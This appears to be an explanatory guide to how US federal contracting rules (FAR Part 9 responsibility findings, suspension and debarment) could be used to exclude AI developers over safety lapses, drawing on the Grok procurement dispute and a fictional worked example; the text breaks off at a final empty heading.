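# Excluding AI developers from government contracts for safety lapses

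## How the US government decides whom it may buy from

Exclusion bars a firm from selling to public agencies. Governments impose it on firms they judge untrustworthy, such as suppliers that defraud an agency, bribe its staff or repeatedly fail to deliver. US agencies now buy the most capable AI models, whose developers have published promises about how they will test the models and contain their dangers. An agency could in principle stop buying from a developer that breaks such a promise. Nobody wrote the exclusion rules for that case, so an official who wants to use them has to rely on general law about which firms deserve public money.

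Most of that law is in the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), which governs most purchases by executive branch agencies. Part 9 covers contractor qualifications, and everything in it follows from one rule about whom the government may deal with.

### Responsible firms only

Under the codified text, *Part 9* (2026), agencies may award contracts only to "responsible" firms, meaning those able and trustworthy enough to perform the contract in question. *Responsibility Determinations Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation* (Manuel, 2014) explained to Congress that an agency assesses price and qualifications from the bid, but responsibility from the firm itself. A firm can therefore make the best offer at the lowest price and still be rejected if the agency does not find it responsible.

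To count as responsible, a firm must have adequate finances, be able to meet the delivery schedule alongside its other business, and have satisfactory records of performance and of integrity and business ethics. It also needs suitable organization, skills, controls and equipment, and must not be legally barred for any other reason. The standard on controls covers safety programs for the goods or services being bought. That wording fits a munitions plant better than a language model, but it does not exclude software.

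The burden is on the firm, because an agency must find it nonresponsible unless the agency has information clearly showing that it is responsible. Under the *FAR Overhaul* version of Part 9, an interim text that most agencies now use, the official's signature on the contract counts as the finding that the firm is responsible. The official must sign a separate determination, with reasons, only when rejecting a firm as nonresponsible.

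According to the Congressional Research Service's *Procurement Debarment and Suspension of Government Contractors* (2015), a court could hold that an agency acted arbitrarily if it excluded a firm over circumstances it already knew about when it found the firm responsible. An agency that signs a contract with an AI developer a month after a widely reported safety failure, and thereby finds the developer responsible, therefore has a weaker case for excluding it over that failure later.

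### The two officials who apply the rule

Two officials decide whether a firm is responsible, each for a different purpose. The contracting officer, who has authority to sign a federal contract, makes a responsibility determination for one award at a time. A firm found not responsible loses that contract, but other agencies can still buy from it.

*A Long Overdue Update*, Sacilotto's briefing paper of August 2025, explains that a suspending and debarring official assesses whether a firm remains presently responsible, either during a contract or when no award is pending. If one agency's official excludes a firm, the firm cannot receive contracts from any executive branch agency. It also cannot receive grants or similar assistance, because the rules for contracts and for grants recognize each other's exclusions. The Congressional Research Service notes that any agency may act, potentially including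 one that has no contract with the firm, though the agency whose contract gave rise to the misconduct usually takes the lead.

Agencies generally may not keep a firm out of government work without opening a suspension or debarment proceeding. If they do, the firm can sue over what lawyers call de facto debarment.

The suspending and debarring official can choose among several measures. Suspension excludes a firm temporarily while an investigation or legal proceeding runs. Debarment excludes a firm for a fixed period. A firm may also accept a voluntary exclusion, an option added to the FAR in January 2025 by the FAR Council, the interagency body that issues the regulation. Alternatively, it may sign an administrative agreement, in which it typically promises reforms and submits to monitoring to avoid exclusion.

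| Measure | Who decides | When it takes effect | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding of nonresponsibility | Contracting officer | Before an award | That award only |
| Suspension | Suspending and debarring official | At once, on notice | While an investigation or legal proceeding runs |
| Proposed debarment | Suspending and debarring official | At once, on notice | Until the official decides on debarment |
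| Debarment | Suspending and debarring official | After the firm has had a chance to respond | A fixed period, generally no more than three years |
| Voluntary exclusion | The firm and the official, by written agreement | On the agreed date | The agreed period |
| Administrative agreement | The firm and the official, by written agreement | In place of an exclusion | The agreed period |

Under the FAR, a firm becomes ineligible for new contracts on the day it receives a notice of proposed debarment, before it has responded. Under the parallel rules for grants, a proposal alone has no such effect. Sacilotto reports that most commenters on the 2025 revision wanted the FAR to follow the grants rule, but the FAR Council refused, partly because contracts are more likely than grants to need an immediate stop.

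All of these measures are discretionary, so an official who finds a valid cause for debarment may still decide against it. The legal test is present responsibility, meaning whether the government can trust the firm now, whatever it did before. The FAR's definitions for suspension and debarment do not include the term. When a commenter asked for a definition, the FAR Council (2025) treated the matter as already considered in an earlier notice on the grants rules. A developer that broke a safety promise last year and has since rebuilt its testing program can argue that it is presently responsible.

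Congress has also written some exclusions into statute for particular offenses, such as criminal violations of the Clean Water Act or underpaying workers on federal construction sites. These exclusions are often mandatory, and the purchasing agency generally cannot waive them. The Congressional Research Service listed 17 of them in 2015, and none concerned the safety of software.

### Where the government publishes exclusions

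Every exclusion goes into the System for Award Management (SAM.gov), a website run by the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency. The excluding agency must enter the record within three working days after the exclusion takes effect. Under *Part 9*, the record gives the firm's name and address, the excluding agency and a contact there, and the exclusion's cause, effect and end date.

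Contracting officers must check these records after offers arrive and again immediately before award. If a firm has an active record as suspended, debarred, proposed for debarment or voluntarily excluded, agencies may not invite offers from it, award it contracts or consent to its use as a subcontractor, unless the agency head finds a compelling reason. A finding of nonresponsibility does not create an exclusion record, but it goes into a separate federal database on contractors' performance and integrity if it is based on the firm's record of performance or ethics and the contract is large enough.

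### A rulebook in the middle of a rewrite

As of late 2026, these rules exist in more than one version. In April 2025 President Trump ordered a simpler and shorter FAR through Executive Order 14275. Hogan Lovells' *FAR council releases multiple RFO proposed rules* (2026) describes the two phases of this work. In the first, during 2025, the FAR Council posted model "deviations", interim replacement texts that an agency can adopt without waiting for formal rulemaking. The second phase, formal rulemaking with public comment, began on June 23, 2026, with proposed rules that left Part 9 untouched.

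Part 9 came in the next batch, on September 18, 2026, with comments due by October 19. By then, eight of 12 planned rulemakings were under way and virtually all federal agencies had adopted the deviations, according to the law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules Covering 16 FAR Parts* (2026). The FAR Council has given no date for final rules. Wiley warns in its running guide, *FAR Overhaul Rulemaking* (2026), that this year's proposals go further than the interim texts, so the wording may change again.

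The interim *FAR Overhaul* text keeps the policy and definitions for suspension and debarment almost word for word, but it makes a larger change to the rules for single awards. Under the codified text, a contracting officer who needs "special standards" of responsibility for a particular purchase develops them with specialists, includes them in the solicitation and applies them to every bidder. An agency buying a frontier model could have used that provision to require a record of completed safety evaluations, for example. The interim text replaces the provision with the word "Reserved". Agencies can still write safety requirements into the contract itself, but they have lost the clearest basis for considering safety when deciding who may compete.

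### What a safety framework is

A safety framework is a developer's published document on how it tests its most capable models for severe risks and limits those risks. Anthropic calls its version a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. They cover risks such as help with biological or chemical weapons and large-scale cyberattacks. Most frameworks set thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The developer tests for these capabilities and promises stronger safeguards once a model has one.

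OpenAI's April 2025 framework, for example, sets a "High" capability threshold in biology and chemistry for models that could give meaningful help to a novice trying to create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI committed not to deploy a model at that level until it had safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm. But if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements after confirming that the risk landscape has changed and publicly acknowledging the adjustment.

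Developers write these frameworks themselves and can amend them. They began as voluntary promises, but since January 2026 a California law, SB 53, has required the largest developers to publish a framework and comply with it. A framework becomes part of a federal contract only if someone writes it in.

"Safety lapse" here covers a breach of a safety framework, a false statement about safety, and a serious incident caused by weak safeguards. An official would have to prove each one differently. A false statement to an agency resembles the dishonesty that procurement officials have dealt with for decades. They have far less precedent for handling a broken promise to the public or an accident that involved no deceit.

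### How agencies buy frontier models

Agencies obtain frontier models, the most capable current general-purpose AI systems, by three main routes, and the route affects which of the rules above apply.

Some agencies deal with the developer directly. In July 2025 the Defense Department announced agreements with Anthropic, Google and xAI, each worth up to $200 million, after a similar award to OpenAI the month before. The department has not committed to spend the full amount. At least the OpenAI and Anthropic awards were "other transaction" agreements, a flexible instrument that the department uses for prototypes, and not FAR contracts. When a commenter asked for the suspension and debarment rules to address such agreements, the FAR Council replied that the FAR covers neither them nor grants. The FAR's requirement of a responsibility determination therefore does not automatically apply to some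 of the best-known purchases of frontier AI.

The second route is OneGov, a GSA program that negotiates one set of terms for all agencies. Under a September 2025 deal, each agency can use xAI's Grok models until March 2027 for $0.42. A month earlier, OpenAI and Anthropic had each offered their models for $1 per agency. At these prices, a developer would lose almost no immediate income if the government excluded it, but it could lose later business. The xAI agreement, for example, includes an upgrade path to enterprise subscriptions with more features and higher usage limits.

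Agencies also get access to models through other companies' products. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models on its government cloud, Amazon sells access to Anthropic's, and the data firm Palantir has built Anthropic's model Claude into software for defense and intelligence users. In such a sale, the contracting officer judges the company that signs the contract. Under *Part 9*, that company generally judges its own subcontractors, although the contracting officer may examine a subcontractor directly when doing so is in the government's interest. A developer can therefore supply a large part of the government without a contracting officer judging its record.

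### The questions an official has to answer

Suppose a developer finds that its new model crosses a danger threshold in the developer's own framework, and releases it anyway without the promised safeguards. One agency uses the model under a direct agreement, another through OneGov, and a third through a cloud provider. An official considering exclusion must settle five questions, in this order.

1. **Was there a lapse?** The official needs evidence of what the developer promised, what it did, and whether an exit clause covered the difference. Much of that evidence sits inside the company.

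2. **Is the lapse a legal ground for exclusion?** The causes in the FAR consist largely of fraud, bribery, false statements, tax offenses and failure to perform contracts. AI safety is not among them. A catch-all provision reaches any other cause "of so serious or compelling a nature" that it affects present responsibility, and much of the legal argument turns on how far that phrase stretches.

3. **Which power fits?** The choices run from refusing a single award, through an administrative agreement, to suspension or debarment. National security officials have a separate power, the supply chain risk designation, which the Defense Department used in its dispute with Anthropic.

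4. **How far does the exclusion reach?** Agencies may let existing contracts run on after a debarment, agency heads can make exceptions, and the three agencies in the example bought the same model under three different sets of rules.

5. **Will it last?** A court may set the decision aside, the developer may reform and ask for early release, and a later administration may drop the policy behind it.

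## Judging a firm's integrity before an award

A contracting officer can refuse an AI developer a single contract by finding it nonresponsible, without asking anyone to suspend or debar it. This is the narrowest power in Part 9 and the quickest to use. But the officer's reasons must relate to that contract, and an agency that keeps refusing the same firm on the same ground may break the law.

### Which standard a safety lapse falls under

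The standard that sounds most apt is a "satisfactory record of integrity and business ethics", which the FAR does not define. Contracting officers have mostly applied it to fraud, bribery and false statements. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the congressional agency that hears bidders' protests, has let them act on an indictment or evidence from an investigation without waiting for a conviction. A developer that told an agency it had run tests it never ran would fail the standard more easily than one that broke a promise to the public.

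An accident without deceit fits better under the standard on organization and controls, which covers quality assurance and safety programs for the services a firm offers. An officer could ask whether the developer has a release process that would stop an untested model from reaching the agency. The officer would not have to judge the firm's honesty, so a refusal to award the contract would be easier to defend.

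Under the codified standard on past performance, a firm that has recently been "seriously deficient" in contract performance is presumed nonresponsible unless the causes were beyond its control or it has corrected them. The interim *FAR Overhaul* text drops the word "seriously", which makes it easier for an agency to apply the presumption after its own deployment of a model goes badly. The presumption concerns performance under contracts, so a failure in a developer's consumer app does not trigger it.

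The officer normally treats affiliated companies as separate but must consider an affiliate's performance and integrity where they may reflect badly on the bidder, so a developer cannot escape its record simply by selling through a new subsidiary.

### The records an officer must consult

Before awarding a contract above the simplified acquisition threshold, generally $350,000, the officer must check the Federal Awardee Performance and Integrity Information System (FAPIIS). This database covers five years and includes terminations for default, findings of nonresponsibility, and criminal, civil and administrative proceedings connected with federal contracts or grants. The officer decides how much weight to give each entry. Entries about completely different products, or about exclusions that have ended, may be irrelevant.

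If the officer finds relevant proceedings, defaults or findings in FAPIIS, the officer must ask the firm for more information. Before making the award, the officer must also notify the suspension and debarment official if the matter seems to merit it. The redline of *Part 9* shows a small change that favors the government. Under the old wording, the firm supplied whatever additional information it "deems necessary" to prove its responsibility. The interim text removes those words and requires the officer to request additional information.

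FAPIIS will rarely have a record of an AI safety lapse, since few lapses so far have led to proceedings over a federal contract. The officer may also use other sources, and the FAR lists publications, customers, suppliers and other government agencies among them. For example, an officer may read a developer's published test results, a news investigation or a government laboratory's evaluation of the model.

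The FAR also used to contain procedures for ordering a preaward survey, a formal inspection of a firm's capabilities. Those procedures are now in the *Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Companion*, a handbook of nonbinding advice for contracting staff. It discourages routine surveys and advises against them for commercial products unless circumstances are exceptional. Agencies generally buy frontier models as commercial products, so an officer who wanted outside experts to inspect a developer's safety testing would have to explain why the case was exceptional.

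Agencies can skip much of this scrutiny when they buy through OneGov. An order at $0.42 or $1 is far below the threshold for the mandatory FAPIIS check. The GAO has also held that an agency ordering from a GSA schedule, a catalog of prenegotiated contracts, does not have to judge the seller's responsibility again, because a GSA officer did so for all agencies when awarding the schedule contract.

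### What the firm certifies, and what its silence means

In larger purchases, a bidder must also certify whether it or its principals are currently excluded, and whether in the past three years they have been convicted or had civil judgments against them for offenses such as contract fraud, bribery or false statements. It must disclose pending charges, unpaid federal taxes and recent terminations for default. For contracts expected to exceed $750,000, firms with more than $10 million in active federal contracts and grants must report certain proceedings from the past five years that arose from federal awards.

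None of these questions covers AI safety. A short-lived 2016 rule added labor-law violations, but the questions no longer cover those either. A developer that had paid California a penalty for breaching its own safety framework could truthfully answer "no" to every question, provided no court had found that it made false statements.

The officer can still ask for information, and because the burden is on the firm, missing information counts against it. A firm that leaves out a certification or other information the officer requested must get a chance to supply it. If the firm still refuses, the officer may reject it for that reason.

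This is probably the most useful rule in the subpart for someone investigating a safety lapse. An officer who has read that a developer skipped a promised test can ask for the test report and an account of who approved the release, without having to prove the claim. The FAR generally forbids the agency to disclose information gathered for a responsibility determination, subject to freedom of information law, so the developer has less reason to withhold trade secrets. The request must concern whether the firm can perform this contract properly, so a demand for every internal safety document would be hard to justify if the contract is for a tool that drafts emails.

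### Special standards in the solicitation

An agency can use the codified text's provision on special standards to announce a safety requirement before bids arrive, instead of asking questions afterward. The GAO calls such specific, objective requirements "definitive responsibility criteria", and a bidder that fails one cannot lawfully win the contract.

"A demonstrated commitment to AI safety" is too vague to serve as such a criterion. A workable version might require each bidder to show that an outside evaluator had tested its release process within the past year. The officer could check that by reading a document, and so could a rival bidder that wanted to protest.

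The interim text, which the FAR Council released on August 21, 2025, through the *FAR Overhaul New Model Deviation Text* (2025), omits the provision on special standards. The section was still empty in the Department of Energy's *RFO Parts 9 and 52 Model Text* (2026). However, the *Companion* advises that contracting offices "may" develop special standards and should set them out in the solicitation. It warns against standards so restrictive that only one firm can meet them, unless the agency has proper justification.

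An agency using the interim text can therefore still announce a safety standard, but one that depends on past contracts may be open to challenge. Both versions forbid an officer to reject a firm solely because it lacks relevant performance history. The codified text made an exception for special standards, and the interim text deletes that exception along with the section. A young AI company could argue that an agency now breaks the rule if it requires years of completed safety evaluations on earlier contracts. A requirement about the company's current testing process would be easier to defend.

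Agencies can also use a qualified bidders list, which names firms that have met set criteria before any purchase begins. Schwabe's *Updates to FAR Contractor Qualifications, Protests, Quality Assurance, and Terminations* (2025) reports that the FAR Council's training material recommends these lists for high-risk projects and for purchases where strict regulatory compliance is critical. The *Companion* suggests them for recurring software purchases, to settle security and legal terms in advance. An agency could use one to screen developers' safety testing once instead of in every competition, but it would have to justify the requirement and give other firms a chance to qualify.

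### How the GAO and the courts review the decision

Contracting officers have wide discretion in judging a firm's integrity and in deciding how much information to gather first. A rejected firm can protest to the Government Accountability Office, which will generally uphold the rejection unless it was unreasonable or made in bad faith. The firm can also sue in the Court of Federal Claims.

A losing competitor may also challenge a decision that the winner was responsible. The leading case is *Impresa Construzioni Geom. Domenico Garufi v. United States*, which the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit decided in 2001. The US Navy had awarded a joint venture a contract for services at an air station in Sicily. Italian prosecutors had pursued a case for bid rigging and Mafia ties against the man alleged to control the venture's member companies, and an Italian court had put the companies under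 an administrator. The Navy's contracting officer still found the venture responsible and gave no explanation.

The court held that the officer did not have to explain a positive finding, but that a court could set one aside if it lacked a rational basis or violated a regulation. On these facts, it ordered the officer to testify about what he had known and how he had decided. The lower court later ruled that he had not gathered enough information to judge the venture's integrity. The GAO had seldom reviewed positive findings, but it widened its rules soon afterward and now hears a protest if there is evidence that the officer unreasonably ignored relevant information.

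Under *Impresa*, an officer buying AI who knows of a serious, credible allegation about a developer should look into it and record the result. But only a firm with a direct economic interest in the award can protest, which excludes advocacy groups and safety researchers. An officer's failure to ask about a safety lapse will therefore reach the GAO only if a competitor thinks a protest is worth the cost.

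### When repeated refusals become a debarment

A nonresponsibility finding covers only one contract, so an agency might be tempted to issue the same finding each time an unwelcome developer bids. The developer would then lose all its business with the agency without the notice and hearing rights that come with debarment.

In *Old Dominion Dairy Products v. Secretary of Defense* (1980), the Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit considered the case of a company that sold dairy products to American bases overseas and depended on military contracts. After an audit raised doubts about the company's honesty, Air Force contracting officers turned it down for lack of integrity without first telling it about the accusation. The court ruled that when the government effectively shuts a firm out of virtually all government work by charging it with dishonesty, the constitutional guarantee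 of due process requires the government to notify the firm of the charges as soon as possible and let it respond before acting.

Later courts have found de facto debarment where an agency said it would not deal with a firm, or acted as if it had decided not to. Two refusals on the same facts are not automatically de facto debarment. If two competitions close within a month of each other, the second officer may reasonably reach the same conclusion from the same current evidence. A finding of de facto debarment becomes more likely when later officers copy the first finding, ignore what the firm has since fixed, or follow a superior's instruction.

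The FAR's record-keeping makes it easy for contracting officers to copy one another's refusals. In larger purchases, a refusal based on integrity or past performance goes into FAPIIS within three working days and normally becomes public 14 days later. Every other agency considering the firm for a large contract will then see it. If the reason is serious enough to justify refusing the developer everywhere, the officer should refer the case to the suspending and debarring official instead of relying on other officers to repeat the finding.

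### The dispute over Grok

In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic remarks on the social network X and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologized and blamed an update to a code path. Within a week it announced Grok for Government, a set of products it said every agency could buy through GSA.

GSA then appeared to hesitate. FedScoop's *Grok for Government appears stalled for now* (2025) reported that the agency launched its own AI platform that August without Grok, while it signed deals with OpenAI and Anthropic. *Wired* had reported that a planned xAI deal collapsed because of the posts. GSA said that its safety team was still testing the model and that no one should read a model's absence as "exclusion or a final determination". This was also legally prudent, because an open refusal to deal with xAI would have invited a claim of de facto debarment.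 The claim would have been weak, though, because xAI had just won its agreement with the Defense Department.

On August 28, a coalition led by the consumer group Public Citizen asked the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets purchasing policy for the executive branch, to block Grok. GSA signed its OneGov deal with xAI four weeks later. An official told FedScoop that the agency's safety team had tested Grok 4 for systemic bias and judged it safe (*GSA nominee open to reviewing Grok AI selection process*, 2025). At his confirmation hearing in October, Edward Forst, the nominee to run GSA, promised to review how the agency had chosen Grok but would not commit to pausing its use.

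The coalition tried again on October 29. Public Citizen's *Urgent Follow-Up on Federal Procurement of Grok AI* (2025), signed by 25 groups, asked OMB to suspend the deployment until someone had checked Grok against the government's AI rules, and to require that any safety tests be published. It relied on an executive order requiring "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral models, and on OMB memos that tell agencies to stop using AI whose risks they cannot mitigate. GSA and OMB did not respond to questions about the letter, according to FedScoop's *Advocacy groups escalate fight over Grok in government after OneGov deal* (2025).

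All of those arguments concern the product, but a contracting officer applying Part 9 would have had to assess the company. The letter contained no request to find xAI nonresponsible. In mid-July, an officer could have refused an award under the controls standard, because xAI's own explanation suggested that a faulty change could reach the public unchecked. The company had also released Grok 4 that month without publishing safety test results, so the officer could have requested them and counted a failure to provide them against the firm. The integrity standard would have given weaker grounds for refusing an award, because offensive output does not show that a company lied.

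By late September the case for refusal had weakened. xAI had published a safety report on Grok 4 in August, and an officer would have needed a reason to reject the findings of GSA's own testers. The best remaining argument was that a test for bias shows little about how carefully xAI controls later updates. The officer might have been judging the reseller Carahsoft instead of xAI, since FedScoop found that Carahsoft had earlier listed xAI's products under its own GSA contract.

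In January 2026, users of X used Grok to turn photographs of real women, and in some cases children, into sexualized images. California's attorney general opened an investigation. That same month, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that Grok would run on his department's networks. In February, the coalition again asked OMB to suspend Grok.

### Where refusals go wrong

An officer who wanted to refuse xAI a contract over those images would have to explain in the finding why the misconduct makes the firm a bad risk for that particular contract. The most common mistake is to describe only the misconduct. Generating images on a social network is a different service from summarizing agency documents with a text model, so the officer would need evidence of a shared cause, such as one team approving releases of both products without adequate tests.

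Some refusals fail because the officer simply adopted someone else's conclusion. A news story or another agency's finding is a reason to investigate, but the officer must still reach an independent judgment. Other refusals fail because they rely on old facts. Under the FAR, the officer must decide whether the firm *currently* meets the standards, so the file should record what the developer has changed since the lapse and why the changes fall short.

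Agencies also get into trouble when they hold one bidder to a requirement that was not in the solicitation. If safety evaluations are essential to the purchase, the agency should tell every bidder before offers are made. When a contracting officer refuses a small AI company, the decision is not final. The Small Business Administration reviews the refusal and can certify the company as competent, and the agency must then award it the contract.

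## How a suspension or debarment proceeds, step by step

When a firm seems too untrustworthy for any agency to deal with, the case goes to an agency's suspending and debarring official. Subpart 9.4 of the FAR sets out the steps. Each agency writes its own detailed procedures, which must be as informal as practical while remaining fundamentally fair. A firm can lose access to new federal contracts on the first day and wait months for a final decision.

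### Referral

Contracting officers, inspectors general, auditors and prosecutors refer cases. Some firms report themselves, hoping to settle before the official acts. The FAR requires every agency to have procedures for prompt reporting, investigation and referral, but it prescribes no form or deadline. A good referral includes the documents the official will need, such as the contract, inspection reports and correspondence.

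If several agencies have an interest in the firm, the Interagency Suspension and Debarment Committee, on which the agencies' officials sit, must choose a lead agency before any of them starts a proceeding.

### The causes an official can cite

An official may debar a firm only for a cause in section 9.406-2 of the FAR. The causes fall into four groups:

- **Convictions and civil judgments.** These cover fraud or crime connected with a public contract, antitrust violations in bidding, bribery, theft, falsified records, false statements, tax evasion, and false "Made in America" labels. Any other offense showing a lack of business integrity also counts if it seriously and directly affects present responsibility.
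- **Misconduct the agency proves itself.** This group includes serious violations of a government contract, drug-free workplace violations, unfair trade practices, more than $10,000 in delinquent federal taxes, and false certifications about arms control treaties. It also includes a principal's knowing failure to disclose certain crimes, false claims or overpayments connected with a federal contract.
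- **Immigration violations.** The Secretary of Homeland Security or the Attorney General determines that the firm broke the employment rules, and the firm cannot contest that finding in the debarment proceeding.
- **The catch-all**, for any other cause serious enough to affect present responsibility.

The FAR defines the first group broadly. A "civil judgment" can include a settlement that disposes of a court case and creates liability for the wrongful acts, and a "conviction" can include a deferred prosecution.

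The causes for suspension, listed in section 9.407-2, are mostly the same as those for debarment. The official needs only adequate evidence that the firm committed the offense, not a conviction. But the suspension list omits violations of a government contract, so an official must use the catch-all cause to suspend a firm purely for bad performance.

### Choosing the first move

The official can begin by asking the firm to explain itself in an optional pre-notice letter, often called a show-cause letter. Agencies like to assess problems early and resolve them quickly where they can, according to Maynard Nexsen's *FAR Council Publishes Final Rule to Update Suspension and Debarment Procedures*. The drawback is that the letter doesn't exclude the firm, which can keep winning contracts while it drafts a reply.

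Suspension takes effect at once. One of the two requirements for imposing it is "adequate evidence" of a cause, which the FAR defines as enough information to support a reasonable belief that the act occurred. In *Horne Brothers v. Laird* (1972), the Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit compared this standard to the probable cause that police need for an arrest. The official considers how much information there is, how credible it is, and whether anything corroborates the important allegations. An indictment is enough by itself, and so are official findings by a federal, state or local body.

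The other requirement is an immediate need to protect the government. It is not hard to meet, since the official may infer the need from the nature of the misconduct or from the firm's business with the government.

A notice of proposed debarment also excludes the firm at once, but the FAR does not require the official to find an immediate need before sending it. The notice must state a cause and give reasons. To debar the firm, the official must then prove the cause by a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not), unless a court has already convicted the firm or entered a judgment against it.

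| Step | What the official needs | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-notice letter | No set standard | None in the FAR |
| Suspension | Adequate evidence and an immediate need | 12 months, or 18 if a prosecutor asks, unless legal proceedings begin |
| Notice of proposed debarment | A listed cause and specific reasons | The firm has 30 days to respond |
| Decision to debar | A preponderance of the evidence, or a conviction or civil judgment | 45 days after the record closes, if no material facts are in dispute and no suspension is in effect |
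| Debarment | A period that fits the seriousness of the cause | Generally no more than three years |

Suspension suits a case in which investigators are still collecting facts. It can continue past 18 months only if there is a criminal case or a civil case involving the government, so an official who chooses it should check whether such a case is likely. An agency's own inquiry or a lawsuit by the firm's customers is not enough. If the agency already has its evidence, a proposed debarment is usually the better choice.

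### Why a proposal excludes contractors but not grant recipients

A proposed debarment under the grants rules does not exclude anyone, unlike one under the contracting rules. The FAR Council defended this difference in its proposed revision (Federal Register, 2024). It argued that a contractor must deliver exactly what the government ordered, usually for the government's own use, while a grant recipient works toward broader program goals to benefit the public. The council also cited recurring appropriations language that bars agencies from contracting with recently convicted corporations unless an agency has considered excluding them.

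Commenters answered that the appropriations language requires an agency only to consider exclusion, which it can do without excluding anyone. They also pointed out that an official facing an emergency can already suspend the firm. This second objection is strong because it means a proposal's immediate effect matters most when the official could not have justified a suspension. The council replied in the Federal Register (2025) that it saw no overuse of immediate exclusions and that officials could send a pre-notice letter instead.

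A developer that holds both contracts and grants can't receive more of either once an agency proposes to debar it under the FAR, but it can still receive both if the agency proposes debarment under the grants rules.

### The notice and the firm's response

The official can send the notice by mail, by private delivery service or to the email address in the firm's SAM.gov registration. It must describe the conduct in enough detail for the firm to answer, name the cause, and explain the agency's procedures and the effects of exclusion. A suspension notice must also describe the irregularities, but it does not have to reveal the government's evidence. If the official wants to exclude affiliates too, the notice must name them, and they must get their own chance to respond.

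The firm then has 30 days after receiving the notice to submit information and argument, in person, in writing or through a representative. A general denial is not enough to dispute the facts, so the firm must identify specific facts that contradict the notice. It must also disclose its affiliates, earlier exclusions, and related criminal and civil proceedings.

Firms often ask for more time and for the record behind the agency's action. *Understanding Procurement-Based Suspension and Debarment in Federal Contracting* (McAdams, Elling and colleagues, 2026) states that the agency must provide that record. But the FAR Council refused to require agencies to attach it to the notice or supply it within five days of a request, and said that agencies may decide whether to disclose it before the decision. Officials would still be wise to provide it, since a firm that has not seen the evidence can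 more easily persuade a court that it had no fair chance to answer.

McAdams and colleagues advise firms to have outside lawyers investigate the allegations. The findings are then privileged, and the firm can share them if they are favorable. The official should therefore ask what the investigators examined, and should not assume that a report is complete.

### When the facts are in dispute

If the firm's response raises a genuine dispute over material facts, the agency must hold a fact-finding proceeding. The firm can appear with a lawyer, submit documents, call witnesses and confront the agency's witnesses. The agency makes a transcript unless both sides agree to do without one.

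The official may ask someone else to find the facts, but can reject those findings only after specifically determining that they are arbitrary and capricious or clearly erroneous.

A firm has no right to this proceeding if the debarment rests on a conviction or civil judgment, or if the suspension rests on an indictment. In a suspension, the agency can also refuse to hold the proceeding if the Justice Department or a state or local prosecutor advises that it would harm the government's case in court.

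### The decision

Once the government proves a cause for debarment, the firm has the burden of showing that it is presently responsible and that debarment is unnecessary. Before debarring a firm, the official should consider 17 mitigating and aggravating factors, none of which is decisive. In a suspension, the official may consider them but does not have to.

Ten of the factors predate the rule that took effect on January 17, 2025. They mainly concern how the firm behaved before and after the misconduct: whether it had effective controls, reported the problem promptly, cooperated, paid what it owed, disciplined those responsible, made reforms, and had enough time for them to work. Another is whether management understands how serious the misconduct was.

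The 2025 rule added seven more factors, most of which can count against the firm. The official now considers any pattern of wrongdoing, the actual or potential harm, who planned the misconduct and how senior they were, how widespread it was, and whether the firm's principals tolerated it. The official also considers similar exclusions and administrative agreements elsewhere, and any other factor that fits the case. Because potential harm counts, the official can weigh a danger that never materialized.

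The same rule added pre-notice letters to the FAR and allowed remote hearings and notice by email. It also gives officials 45 days from the close of the record to decide undisputed cases, instead of the previous 30 working days from receiving the firm's submission. Officials can now extend the 45 days for good cause. The record closes when the firm's time to respond runs out. The FAR sets no deadline for a decision after fact-finding.

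A written notice of debarment must state the reasons, the dates and that the debarment applies across the government. If the firm was suspended first, the official must take the time it spent suspended into account when setting the length of the debarment. The official can extend a debarment later, but not solely on the original facts, and can shorten it if the firm produces new evidence, changes owners or removes the cause.

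The interim *FAR Overhaul* text leaves these steps essentially intact. Sacilotto describes its changes to subpart 9.4 as minimal and not substantive.

### How administrative agreements work

The official and the firm can settle through an administrative agreement at any point, even before a notice goes out. The FAR sets few requirements for its contents. A typical agreement lasts about three years and requires the firm to improve its compliance program, pay for an independent monitor and report regularly to the agency. It usually also makes a breach a cause for debarment. In 2014 the Environmental Protection Agency ended BP's exclusion over the Deepwater Horizon oil spill with a five-year agreement on ethics, corporate governance and process safety. An independent auditor reviewed the company's compliance with it every year.

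The official should post the agreement in FAPIIS, the contractor integrity database, within three working days. Commenters on the 2025 rule asked for an exception for firms that came forward voluntarily, but the FAR Council concluded that the statute does not allow one. Parts of an agreement can stay confidential under freedom of information exemptions.

In return for these promises, the government gives up its power to exclude the firm on the facts the agreement covers. The official should find out what happened before signing and define the covered facts narrowly. Otherwise the firm may argue that the agreement also protects it from exclusion over lapses that come to light later.

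### A worked example

Larkfield AI is a fictional developer. Its contract with an agency requires it to run a set of tests before every model update, and it has sent the agency reports of two tests it never ran.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| January 11, 2027 | The contracting officer finds that no logs exist for the two tests and refers the case. |
| February 1 | The official sends a pre-notice letter and asks for an answer by March 3. Larkfield can still win contracts. |
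| March 3 | Larkfield blames one engineer and supplies no documents. |
| March 15 | The official emails a notice of proposed debarment for a serious violation of the contract. Larkfield is excluded from that day. |
| March 18 | This is the last day for the agency to enter the exclusion in SAM.gov. |
| April 14 | On the 30th day, Larkfield responds with messages suggesting that its managers did not know. |
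| **If they settle** | |
| May 24 | Larkfield signs a three-year administrative agreement with an outside monitor, and the official withdraws the proposal. |
| May 27 | This is the target date for posting the agreement in FAPIIS. |
| **If they do not settle** | |
| June 29 | Fact-finding begins. The engineer testifies that a manager approved the reports. |
| July 16 | The fact-finder issues written findings that the manager knew. |
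| August 2 | The official debars Larkfield, counting the three years from March 15, 2027. |
| March 14, 2030 | The debarment ends. |

Blaming the engineer would not have protected Larkfield even if the engineer had been at fault, because an agency can attribute an employee's serious misconduct to the firm if it occurred in the course of the employee's duties. If Larkfield had admitted the facts and argued only that it had reformed, the official would have had until May 29 to decide.

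Suppose the official had suspended Larkfield on March 15 instead. The official would have had to warn the Justice Department by February 14, 2028, that the suspension was about to expire. Without a court case, it would have ended in mid-March unless a prosecutor requested an extension, which could have lasted until mid-September.

### Court review and the errors that overturn decisions

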